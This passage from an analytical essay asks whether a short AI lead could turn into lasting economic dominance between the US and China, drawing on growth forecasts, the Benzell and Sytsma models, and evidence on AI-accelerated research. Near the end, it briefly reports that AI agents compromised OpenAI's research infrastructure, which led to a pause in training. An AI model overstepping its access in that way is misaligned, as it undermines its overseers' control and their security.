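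Much less is known about China. The Council of Economic Advisers compares the two countries' investment, models and computing power, but gives no figure for AI's contribution to Chinese growth. It cites an estimate that China's public sector would spend $56 billion on AI in 2025, about 0.3 percent of Chinese GDP at market exchange rates. Large companies such as Alibaba also spend heavily, so the total is higher, but a sum of that size can't have added much to growth. Nobody has shown that AI has yet changed the gap between the two economies.

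### Forecasts and the time they imply

The White House economists also collected forecasts of how much AI will eventually raise GDP. The lowest is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and the highest conventional forecast is by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, in a Bank for International Settlements paper. Forecasts by the consultancies Oxford Economics and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and by Goldman Sachs fall in between.

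Since parity ends when one state is 20 percent ahead, these forecasts can be turned into times. If two economies start out equal and one grows faster by a rate g, the gap reaches 20 percent after

years = ln(1.2) / ln(1 + g)

An advantage of one percentage point a year opens that gap in about 18 years, two points in about 9, and five points in just under 4. The last column of the table shows how long the gap would take to open under each forecast if only one state received the gain and the gain continued at the same rate.

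| Forecast | Gain in GDP | Extra growth per year | Years to open a 20% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% in 10 years | 0.1–0.2 points | 115–200 |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% in 8 years | 0.2–0.5 points | 37–82 |
| Goldman Sachs (world) | 7% in 10 years | 0.7 points | 27 |
| PwC, highest (world) | 15% in 10 years | 1.4 points | 13 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% in 10 years | 1.8–3.8 points | 5–10 |

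The growth from AI investment so far does not rule out the lowest forecasts, although the Council of Economic Advisers suggests that it does. AI investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, but that figure measures the effect of building AI, while Acemoglu forecast the gain from using it. A country could spend heavily on data centres and still get only a 1 percent gain from them in the end. The weakness of the low forecasts is their age. Acemoglu wrote in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's skilled work on their own, and he assumed that AI could profitably take over only a small share of tasks.

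Even at the highest growth rate forecast in the table, ending parity would take far longer than the current AI lead is likely to last. The leader's economy would have to grow about 31 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a 20 percent gap in eight months, and 44 points faster to open it in six. The Council of Economic Advisers cites only one estimate in that range, Robin Hanson's calculation that the economy could grow by 45 percent a year or more if machines could do every human task.

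These times also overstate what a lead can do, because a follower with good models gets most of the gain too. If every improvement from AI reaches the follower's economy eight months after the leader's, the gap in output never exceeds 0.7 percent when AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, or 2.5 percent at Aldasoro's highest figure. A growth advantage that lasts for years needs another source, such as more computing power, faster adoption or a different labour force.

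### Can AI workers replace people?

Estimates like these treat AI as a tool that makes an existing economy somewhat more productive. CSET warns that this view overlooks the possibility that machines could gradually take over human cognitive work, which could eventually affect national power as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Organski thought that population set an upper limit on a country's power, but that limit may no longer hold if software can do the work of people the country doesn't have.

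How much an AI worker counts depends on the measure. An extra 10 percent of output raises GDP equally whether it comes from more people or more software. A country's score on Beckley's index rises by 21 percent if the extra output comes from software, but by only 10 percent if it comes from a larger population. The difference seems reasonable, since software needs chips and electricity but no food, schooling or pension.

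China has more to gain than the United States from AI that can do human work, because its working-age population is shrinking. According to projections in *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (Beckley 2025), China will lose about 240 million people of working age, or 24.5 percent, over the next 25 years, while the United States will gain about 8 million, or 3.7 percent. To make up for the loss, each remaining Chinese worker would have to produce 32 percent more. That would require an extra 1.1 percent of productivity growth a year, which is about what many economists expect AI to provide.

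But the United States would get AI too, and a technology that helps both countries equally would not offset China's relative decline in workers. China's workforce will shrink by 27 percent relative to the American workforce. To cancel this, China would have to gain about 1.3 percentage points a year more from AI than the United States does, for 25 years.

### The model by Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye

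*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to combine population and AI. Its model divides the world into 17 regions, some of them single countries such as the United States and China. The simulated people work, save, raise children and retire, and can live to 100. Their governments tax them to pay for pensions, health care and schools. Births, deaths and migration follow the United Nations' forecasts.

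Each region produces output from capital and three kinds of labour:

output = A × K^α × L₁^β₁ × L₂^β₂ × L₃^β₃

Here K is capital, the three Ls are low-, middle- and high-skilled labour, and A is general productivity. The exponents add up to 1, and each is the share of income that goes to its input. Benzell and colleagues represent automation and AI as a rise in α, capital's share. In the United States, this share was 34 percent in 2017. It reaches 37 percent by 2050 in the baseline and 60 percent in the scenario they call transformative AI. Each year, every region uses either its 2017 technology or the latest one, whichever would produce more.

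They ran the model with the UN's population forecasts from both 2017 and 2024. The later forecast assumes far fewer births in China and more immigration to the United States. It puts China's population in 2100 at about 640 million, down from just over a billion in the earlier forecast.

| UN forecast | AI scenario | US share of world output, 2100 | China's share, 2100 | China as % of US, 2050 | China as % of US, 2100 |
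|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Baseline | 11.2% | 25.6% | 147 | 228 |
| 2017 | Transformative AI | 20.3% | 29.5% | 63 | 145 |
| 2024 | Baseline | 14.4% | 14.9% | 135 | 104 |
| 2024 | Transformative AI | 25.3% | 16.9% | 59 | 67 |

With the 2024 population forecast, China and the United States have almost equal output in 2100 at baseline. Transformative AI, the paper's most dramatic AI scenario, puts China at 67 percent of the American level, well below the parity band. Replacing the 2017 forecast with the 2024 one, which reflects seven years of disappointing birth figures, had a larger effect. It cut China's output relative to America's by a factor of 2.2, compared with about 1.5 for transformative AI.

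In 2050, unlike in 2100, AI has a larger effect than population. Transformative AI cuts China's relative output by a factor of 2.3, while using the new population forecast lowers it by a factor of only 1.1. Fewer births in the 2020s don't shrink the workforce until the 2040s, whereas in this scenario AI has finished advancing by 2050. AI therefore matters more for assessing the risk of war in the next 25 years than one would conclude from the figures for 2100.

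Other assumptions about population matter about as much as AI does. If the United States ended all net immigration in 2025, China's output in 2100 would be 173 percent of America's instead of 104 percent. If women everywhere had half a child fewer than the UN expects, China's output would be 68 percent of America's, almost the same as with transformative AI.

The baseline also contains a kind of transition that Organski didn't have in mind, in which the larger state declines into parity. China passes the United States, stands at 135 percent of its output in 2050 and falls back into the parity band by 2075 as its population shrinks.

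### Why the United States gains so much

The American advantage in this model comes from higher wages, not better AI. Each region can adopt its own version of the latest technology at any time, and China's version is at least as capital-intensive as the American one. A technology that saves labour is worth more where labour is expensive, and in the model Chinese wages were about 20 percent of American wages in 2017. The United States therefore adopts transformative AI immediately, while China waits until 2042. With the less transformative baseline technology, China adopts in 2024.

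Most of the American gain comes from investment. Benzell and colleagues assume that, with the same capital and labour, each extra percentage point in capital's share raises output by 0.3 percent, so the 23 extra points in the transformative scenario would directly raise American output by about 7 percent. Yet American output in 2050 is 90 percent higher than it would have been without transformative AI, largely because savings from the rest of the world are invested in American machines and data centres. World output is only 2 percent higher that year, and Chinese output is 17 percent lower.

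This result depends on Chinese savers being free to finance American automation, but China restricts the movement of capital abroad and the United States restricts Chinese investment in sensitive industries. If more Chinese savings stayed at home, capital would be cheaper there and China would automate sooner. It already seems to be doing so. In 2024, China installed almost nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, although its workers were still much cheaper.

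Another sign that the model underrates China is that its baseline puts Chinese output at 135 percent of the American level in 2050, when the International Monetary Fund's PPP figures already put it at 134 percent in 2025. Revisions to the price data explain some of the difference. But the model may overrate China in another respect, because it leaves out American controls on chip exports, which could delay Chinese adoption of AI even if China had plenty of capital. The paper is good evidence that population forecasts can outweigh AI over a century. Its estimate of American dominance in 2050 is much less reliable, and it has no bearing on the value of a few months' lead in AI models.

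### Taxation and administration

AI could perhaps change political capacity faster than the other inputs. A tax office can use AI to compare tax returns with bank records and invoices, choose which firms to audit, and answer taxpayers' questions without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise. Ministries can process benefit claims and permits with fewer staff.

In GDP weighted by political capacity, collecting 10 percent more tax counts for as much as producing 10 percent more output. According to Beckley, China's tax receipts fell from 18.5 percent of GDP in 2014 to under 14 percent in 2022. Returning to the 2014 level would raise China's weighted GDP by about 32 percent without any economic growth, if the other parts of the formula stayed the same. Few forecasters expect AI to raise output by that much in a decade.

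AI probably couldn't bring this about, however. Some of the fall was deliberate, since China cut its main rate of value-added tax from 17 to 13 percent in 2018 and 2019, and better software can't restore revenue that a government has chosen to give up. In the United States, too, AI could raise revenue only slightly without new tax laws. Americans fail to pay roughly $700 billion a year of the federal tax they owe. If AI helped to recover a quarter of that, total American tax receipts would rise by only 2 or 3 percent.

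A frontier lead matters even less for political capacity. Matching invoices to tax returns doesn't require the best model, so the tax office of a country behind in AI can do it with last year's model. Differences in what governments know about their citizens, and in what the law lets them do with that information, will probably matter more than differences between models.

AI could also weaken the existing tax system. Most governments rely heavily on taxing wages, and in the transformative scenario workers' share of American income falls from 66 to 40 percent. A 15 percent tax on all wages would then raise only 6 percent of GDP, down from almost 10 percent. Benzell and colleagues find that the American payroll tax rate would have to reach 37.5 percent by 2100 to pay for pensions, compared with 28.2 percent at baseline. Western Europe would have to cut benefits, and so would China before it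 adopts the technology. The researchers conclude that pensions would need to draw on taxes on consumption or capital instead.

In the same scenario, measuring political capacity by tax receipts would understate it. Because the country is so much richer, the average tax on American household income in 2050 falls from 40 to 24 percent. Output is 90 percent higher, but weighted GDP calculated with this tax rate would be only about 13 percent higher, or somewhat more if corporate taxes were included. Yet a government that can meet its needs with lower taxes hasn't become weaker, since it has more room to raise them in a war.

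### Can a state command private AI?

Political capacity also includes mobilisation. When the United States halted the production of civilian cars in February 1942, carmakers needed months to retool for tanks and aircraft. If the government and the company agree, a data centre's chips could switch from serving office workers to running military software the same day, without any retooling.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can require companies to fill government orders before others. The law works better for securing computing power than research, because engineers who object to the work can resign. But diverting computing power to the government would take it away from banks, hospitals and other firms that had come to depend on it, so mobilisation would become more disruptive as AI spreads through the economy.

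China's government has more direct control over its companies, which should make mobilisation easier. Beckley argues that this control also steers money towards firms with political connections and discourages new firms. He cites *Financial Times* reporting that the number of start-ups with venture funding fell from about 51,000 in 2018 to barely 1,200 in 2023. Incomplete records may explain part of the fall, but the trade-off is real, and a state with complete authority over its AI companies can end up with less AI to use.

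Governments also need public consent, even for the peacetime build-up. CFR reports that worries about living costs, jobs and the environment have led some American state governments to resist new data centres, while China's government stages robot exhibitions to encourage enthusiasm. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but it needs local permission as well as money to keep that share.

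### Has the age of rising powers ended?

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Beckley argues more broadly that states could rise quickly only because the Industrial Revolution gave them fast productivity growth, growing populations and armies capable of rapid conquest, and that all three have faded. Five new great powers appeared between 1850 and 1949. Only China has joined them since, and Beckley thinks it may be the last. If he is right, power transition theory would have little left to explain.

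His evidence on China is that its GDP rose from 12 percent of America's in 2000 to 70 percent in 2020, then fell to 64 percent by 2024. These figures use market exchange rates, and the recent fall reflects prices more than production. American prices rose quickly in those years, while Chinese prices stagnated and the yuan weakened. By official figures, China's inflation-adjusted output still grew faster than America's. China's demographic problem is much better evidence for his view, because most of the people who will be of working age in 2050 have already been born.

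Beckley doubts that AI will raise output much. He writes that most economists expect it to add only about one percentage point to annual growth, and that even large gains might take decades. He argues that AI is good at digital work, while the worst shortages are in physical and social work. Hospitals, for example, need nurses more than they need faster scans, in his view. He adds that about 80 percent of firms using generative AI told the consultancy McKinsey that it had made no material difference to their profits.

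He may be right about the next decade, but an extra percentage point of growth a year would still matter. He says advanced economies now grow by barely 1 percent a year, so if one of them gained an extra point and the others did not, it would grow twice as fast. AI could also undermine his claim that shrinking populations now rule out the phoenix factor, the quick recovery of defeated states. If machines could do the rebuilding, a shortage of young workers would matter less.

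The baseline projections by Benzell and colleagues fit Beckley's thesis poorly. Their figures for output and population imply that China's score on Beckley's index rises from 24 percent of the American score in 2017 to 54 percent in 2050 and 71 percent in 2100, because output per person keeps growing as the population falls. This result depends on their assumption that Chinese productivity will nearly catch up, which Beckley would dispute. The projection for India fits the thesis even less well. Indian output reaches 82 percent of America's by 2100, just inside the parity band, although Beckley thinks India lacks the skills and state capacity to become a great power.

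In the same model, transformative AI would do more to prevent the rise of new powers than to enable it. China's score on Beckley's index would be 10 percent of America's in 2050 and 30 percent in 2100. India would not adopt the new technology this century because its labour is so cheap. Even if India kept its full baseline share of world output, it would produce less than half as much as the United States.

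AI would produce a new rising power only if it helped some other country more than it helped the United States. This could happen if AI becomes able to do the physical work that Beckley thinks it can't do. China would then have the most to gain, because it has a shrinking workforce, huge factories and most of the world's new robots. It could make those gains with models several months behind the American frontier.

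## Could a short AI lead become lasting economic dominance?

The estimates so far treat AI as adding a steady amount to growth. If so, an economy eight months behind in AI never trails by more than a few percent. The gap could become far larger if growth sped up as economies got bigger, or if better AI helped the leader build still better AI. Economists often call growth explosive once output rises by about 30 percent a year. Most economists don't expect AI to cause explosive growth, but two researchers have worked out how such growth could affect the balance between states.

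### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson thinks AGI could end this stability, provided it can do physical as well as mental work. An economy today can turn its output into more machines, but it can't quickly turn it into more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and the extra workers would produce still more output. He illustrates the result with a formula:

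Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Suppose one economy starts at 1.2 and the other at 1, which puts them at the edge of parity. If k is 0.1, the smaller economy initially grows at 10 percent a year and the larger at 12 percent.

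| Years | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 12% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 5 (kt = 0.5) | 3 | 30% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 (kt = 0.7) | 7.5 | 75% | 3.3 | 2.25 |
| 8 (kt = 0.8) | 30 | 300% | 5 | 6 |

The gap widens slowly for five years and then very quickly, although the smaller economy also grows to five times its original size. Four months after the last row, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output. Infinite output is impossible, so the formula can only describe the years before some limit slows growth.

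The formula also shows what a head start is worth. If two equal economies follow the same path but one starts L years earlier, then

leader's output / follower's output = 1 + gL

where g is the leader's current growth rate. With an eight-month lead and growth of 3 percent, the gap is 2 percent. It reaches 20 percent, the end of parity, once the leader's economy is growing at 30 percent a year, and 100 percent once it is growing at 150 percent a year. The follower stays exactly eight months behind throughout. A short AI lead could therefore end parity if growth became explosive, even if the lead never got any longer.

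### Trade, imitation and other obstacles

One of the four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so they grow as a group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To pull away from everyone else, a country needs more than half of world output. To reach half, the United States would have to triple its output relative to the rest of the world, which would take more than 11 years even if that ratio rose by 10 percent a year.

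Davidson finds such a rise plausible because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He calculates that a similar increase would take the American share to about 70 percent. He presumably multiplies the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, since multiplying the American share of about a quarter by eight would give more than 100 percent. But Britain is a weak precedent for a fast rise. By Maddison's estimates, its share took 370 years, from 1500 to 1870, to grow eightfold, and reached only about 9 percent.

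The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could reach the threshold more easily than a single state. Organski's theory offers little guidance on this possibility because it treats power as internal to countries and alliances as minor.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, can't produce advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a case where trade suddenly ends and every country's output falls by two thirds. An American economy that produced more than half of world output would keep that share and could still outgrow the rest. He thinks a country might accept the loss if its economy were growing fast enough to recover within a few years. It could also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms.

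This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. Suppose the United States started with 55 percent of world output and lost two thirds of its production, while other countries lost only half of theirs. The US share would fall to 45 percent, and the other countries would pull away instead.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can imitate the leader. He adds a reason specific to AGI, which is that the leader would have an enormous supply of mental labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. For instance, American AI companies could earn the most by selling their systems to German manufacturers, who would then build new kinds of robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there too.

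Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson therefore concludes that the AI leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to block imitation. He thinks a US-led bloc might try this against authoritarian countries by extending its chip controls. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. He is unsure whether the effort would succeed.

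Whether a short lead lasts depends largely on whether followers copy the leader's products with human engineers or with AI. If the leader's AI does decades' worth of research in a year, human engineers abroad who need two years to reproduce a product will always be copying something obsolete. If the follower has AI that is nearly as good, its copying speeds up along with the leader's inventing. A lag of a few months would then be manageable at first, but the leader would make more progress in those months as research got faster.

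The remaining objection is that if 51 equal members of a group of 100 outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Members who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a government can stop parts of its own country from breaking away. His reply works better for a country than for an alliance, which has no government above its members.

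Even a very large lead might not last. Once the leader's economy reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming unclaimed resources, especially in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of those resources. His argument implies that the leader's dominance would be temporary unless it found a way, such as a claim on space, to stop the others from catching up.

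Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it had $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals matched its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Davidson expects capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion. Nine months is therefore much too short unless machines can reproduce extremely fast. He later decided that this was more plausible than he had first thought.

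### Sytsma's model

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a model in which an AI lead can widen without Davidson's formula for growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines its title term as a regime in which economic feedback widens an early lead until nothing the follower can do restores the balance in time. The definition concerns the direction of the gap, so an advantage can be decisive while it is still small. It differs from a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one actor dominate the world by military or other means.

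The model compares a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), the deployment of AI across the economy (z), hardware (h) and other capital (κ). Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means equality, 0.69 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. The gap in output per person is

Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

If populations stay the same, the gap in total output changes by the same factor. The next three equations give the yearly change in each gap once the initial head start has faded:

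change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

change in Δh = μΔy + λhΔh

The coefficient β represents learning by doing, in which companies improve their AI by using it widely. Better AI attracts more use, at a rate given by ρ. Deployment can't greatly exceed what the available hardware supports, and τ sets how strongly a shortage slows it. When hardware is short, Δh replaces Δz in the equations for output and technology, since firms learn only from AI they can actually run. The coefficient μ represents the hardware that a richer economy can afford.

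The three λ coefficients describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower catches up. For example, if λx is −0.14, a technology gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means the leader's better technology helps it improve faster than the follower can copy, so the gap keeps growing. Davidson's uncertainty about imitation amounts to uncertainty about whether λx is positive or negative.

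Sytsma identifies three ways for the gaps to keep widening:

| Source of divergence | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology | λx > 0 | Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI |
| Deployment and learning | βρ > λxλz | Wider use improves AI, which leads to wider use |
| Reinvestment in hardware | βμ > λx(λh + μ) | Higher income pays for hardware, which allows more deployment and learning |

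The last two conditions, which apply when λx is negative, mean that a leader can pull away even while the follower is copying its technology. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, below the 0.04 needed for the leader to pull away, and the gaps eventually shrink by about 10 percent a year. Raising β and ρ to 0.3 brings their product to 0.09, and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 percent a year.

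Reinvestment tends to be slower. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6, and even at 0.9 the gaps would grow by only about 4 percent a year. These calculations assume other capital adjusts quickly. If it adjusts slowly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap takes longer to appear, but the technology gap still widens.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model about 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how often each outcome occurs across the assumptions tried. In every run, the leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Other capital adjusts quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest.

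| Length of initial advantage | Capital adjustment | Gaps shrink | Gaps widen, less than 100-fold | 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
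| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer lead makes the outcome more extreme but hardly changes how often the gaps shrink, because the conditions for divergence in the equations don't include the size or length of the initial lead. A three-month lead is enough to produce divergence if the feedback is strong enough, but even a two-year lead won't produce it if the feedback is too weak.

Self-improving technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, or 96 percent, and those runs took about ten years on average. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, which generally took longer. The loop between deployment and learning drove only two. That loop usually ran short of hardware as deployment grew, after which reinvestment became more important.

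A 100-fold gap is far larger than any gap power transition theory requires. If the two economies started equal, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for 20 years to reach it. The divergent runs that stayed below 100-fold still had an average ratio of 1.3 after 20 years, which would be enough to end parity between two states that started equal.

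China's GDP at market exchange rates is 63 percent of America's. A shift in that ratio by a factor of 1.3 would lower it to 48 percent if the United States were the AI leader, or raise it to 82 percent, just inside the parity band, if China were. A change that size matters to the theory, but 20 years is about as long as an ordinary power transition takes.

### Can a follower intervene late?

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap after the leader had become five times as rich. One strategy, full-stack denial, obstructs the leader's research, hardware and reinvestment together. The other, ecosystem containment, limits where the leader's AI can spread, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. He tried each at three strengths on the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap.

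| Strategy | Strength | Success with self-improvement | Success without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improvement and 6.9 years without it. With self-improvement, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower started early enough, roughly twice the success rate of starting at a fivefold gap.

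The poor results against self-improvement largely reflect how strong Sytsma assumed the interventions would be. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5. If all positive values up to that limit are equally likely, these reductions make λx negative in only 8 and 12 percent of cases, close to the 6 and 12 percent success rates in the table. A blockade that cut the leader off from new chips could have a much larger effect. The success rates without self-improvement are rough because they come from only about 80 runs.

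A follower also needs some way to deny the leader key inputs. China could restrict critical minerals, but the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain. If the United States leads in AI, the follower has the weaker tools, and it might find them harder to use once it was five times poorer.

### How far to trust the numbers

The shares in these simulations are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 percent of runs. All of those runs were bound to diverge, because λz and λh are always negative in his ranges.

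Most of the disagreement about decisive economic advantage is about the coefficient λx. About 78 percent of the draws with self-improvement (positive λx) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Someone who accepts the rest of the model should expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time if they give self-improvement a 10 percent chance, and 24 percent of the time if they give it a 25 percent chance.

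The upper limit of 0.50 rests on a rough calculation. Software progress recently doubled the effective computing power of AI about every six months, which is growth of 1.4 log units a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of it matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed survives imitation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

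This gives the yearly increase in the technology gap, but the model uses it as λx and multiplies it by the existing gap. The results are the same only when the gap is already 1, a 2.7-fold lead. The model therefore understates the effect of this speed-up on a small lead and overstates it on a very large one.

The equations also contain nothing to slow a growing lead. Suppose the leader starts 10 percent ahead and the logarithm of the ratio between the two economies grows by 20 percent a year. The leader would be 20 percent ahead after about three years, twice as rich after ten and about 180 times as rich after twenty. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could stop growing at a large but finite size. The first few years of a simulated lead are therefore more believable than the last few, and the first few are the years that matter for parity.

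The initial advantage in the model also differs from the lags researchers measure between AI models. A six-month advantage means the leader gains ground in technology, deployment and hardware at once for six months. At the middle of Sytsma's range, the leader would be 28 percent ahead in each before the advantage began to fade. The American lead in computing power is already much larger than 28 percent, but nobody has shown a comparable American lead in deployment.

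The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that divergence remains possible, though feedback through deployment is weaker while people still do much of the work. But his formula applies only when AI and people are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one can replace the other) above 1.

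If the elasticity is below 1, people become a bottleneck. At an elasticity of 0.5, an economy that began with equal effective amounts of human and AI labour could at most double its total effective labour by adding AI. A follower that stayed at the starting point would then have at least half the leader's effective labour. Gaps in technology could still grow, but a 100-fold lead would be much harder to reach.

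### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced better evidence about self-improvement in late 2026, after spending eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The main estimate was 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

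Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year.

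The crucial question is whether Anthropic's acceleration will compound. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation for it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so Anthropic may have gained later from the same training method. This is a serious alternative explanation for the first months of Anthropic's acceleration, when METR also thinks causes other than AI were important.

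OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show a sharper change. Cotra and Denain (2026) write in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, in which case the faster improvement would not last.

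A sevenfold change in this measure also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure omits reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that broader capability indices show no matching break in trend.

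AI is clearly doing a lot of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. But the agents needed human help with more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes later, equally uneven results from OpenAI. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run models.

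None of this establishes that λx is positive between countries. That would require the leader's AI to speed up the leader's research more than the follower's AI speeds up the follower's, after allowing for imitation. The best public evidence so far suggests that this isn't happening. The best Chinese models stayed four to eight months behind on broad tests through July 2026, while Anthropic's progress sped up.

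If the leader's research doubles in speed and the follower's does the same six months later, the gap in capability doubles but then stops growing. It keeps growing only if research continues to accelerate or the follower fails to get the speed-up. The new chip restrictions make that failure more likely, because a follower short of computing power can't run as many research agents.

### Bottlenecks outside the models

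OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and to limit progress. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, research can't go more than ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. OpenAI also names computing power as a limit. If computing power is the main limit, the American lead in chips will matter more than the lead in models, and reinvestment in hardware more than self-improvement alone.

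For a short AI lead to become lasting economic dominance, faster AI research also has to speed up growth in the rest of the economy. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that essential tasks which are hard to improve can hold back a whole economy, even one that has automated nearly everything else. Healthcare, construction and electricity supply might grow slowly for years after software research became very fast. Economists had measured a small effect of AI on American productivity by mid-2026, which fits this argument.

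Growth could also fall between slow and explosive. In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, a fully automated economy eventually grows by about 18 percent a year. If two equal economies jumped from 2 percent growth to 18 percent, eight months apart, the leader would end up about 10 percent ahead and stay there, but the two would still be at parity. A short lead would end parity in this case only if the follower automated more slowly or less completely, for example because it lacked chips.

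Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, and Sytsma's model leaves out alliances and most other political responses. Both omissions make a lead look easier to keep. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. If the leading companies slow down for such reasons and their rivals do not, a widening lead could start to shrink.

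Political reactions could also strengthen the feedback. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4 percent of world output, whereas Sytsma's highest value for μ corresponds to spending 10 percent of GDP on AI hardware. A government that feared permanent economic inferiority might try to spend that much. If only the AI leader did so, it could widen its economic lead even if its AI did not improve itself. If the follower did so too, it could offset some of the leader's advantage in hardware, even with somewhat weaker models.

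## Could an AI lead bring military dominance?

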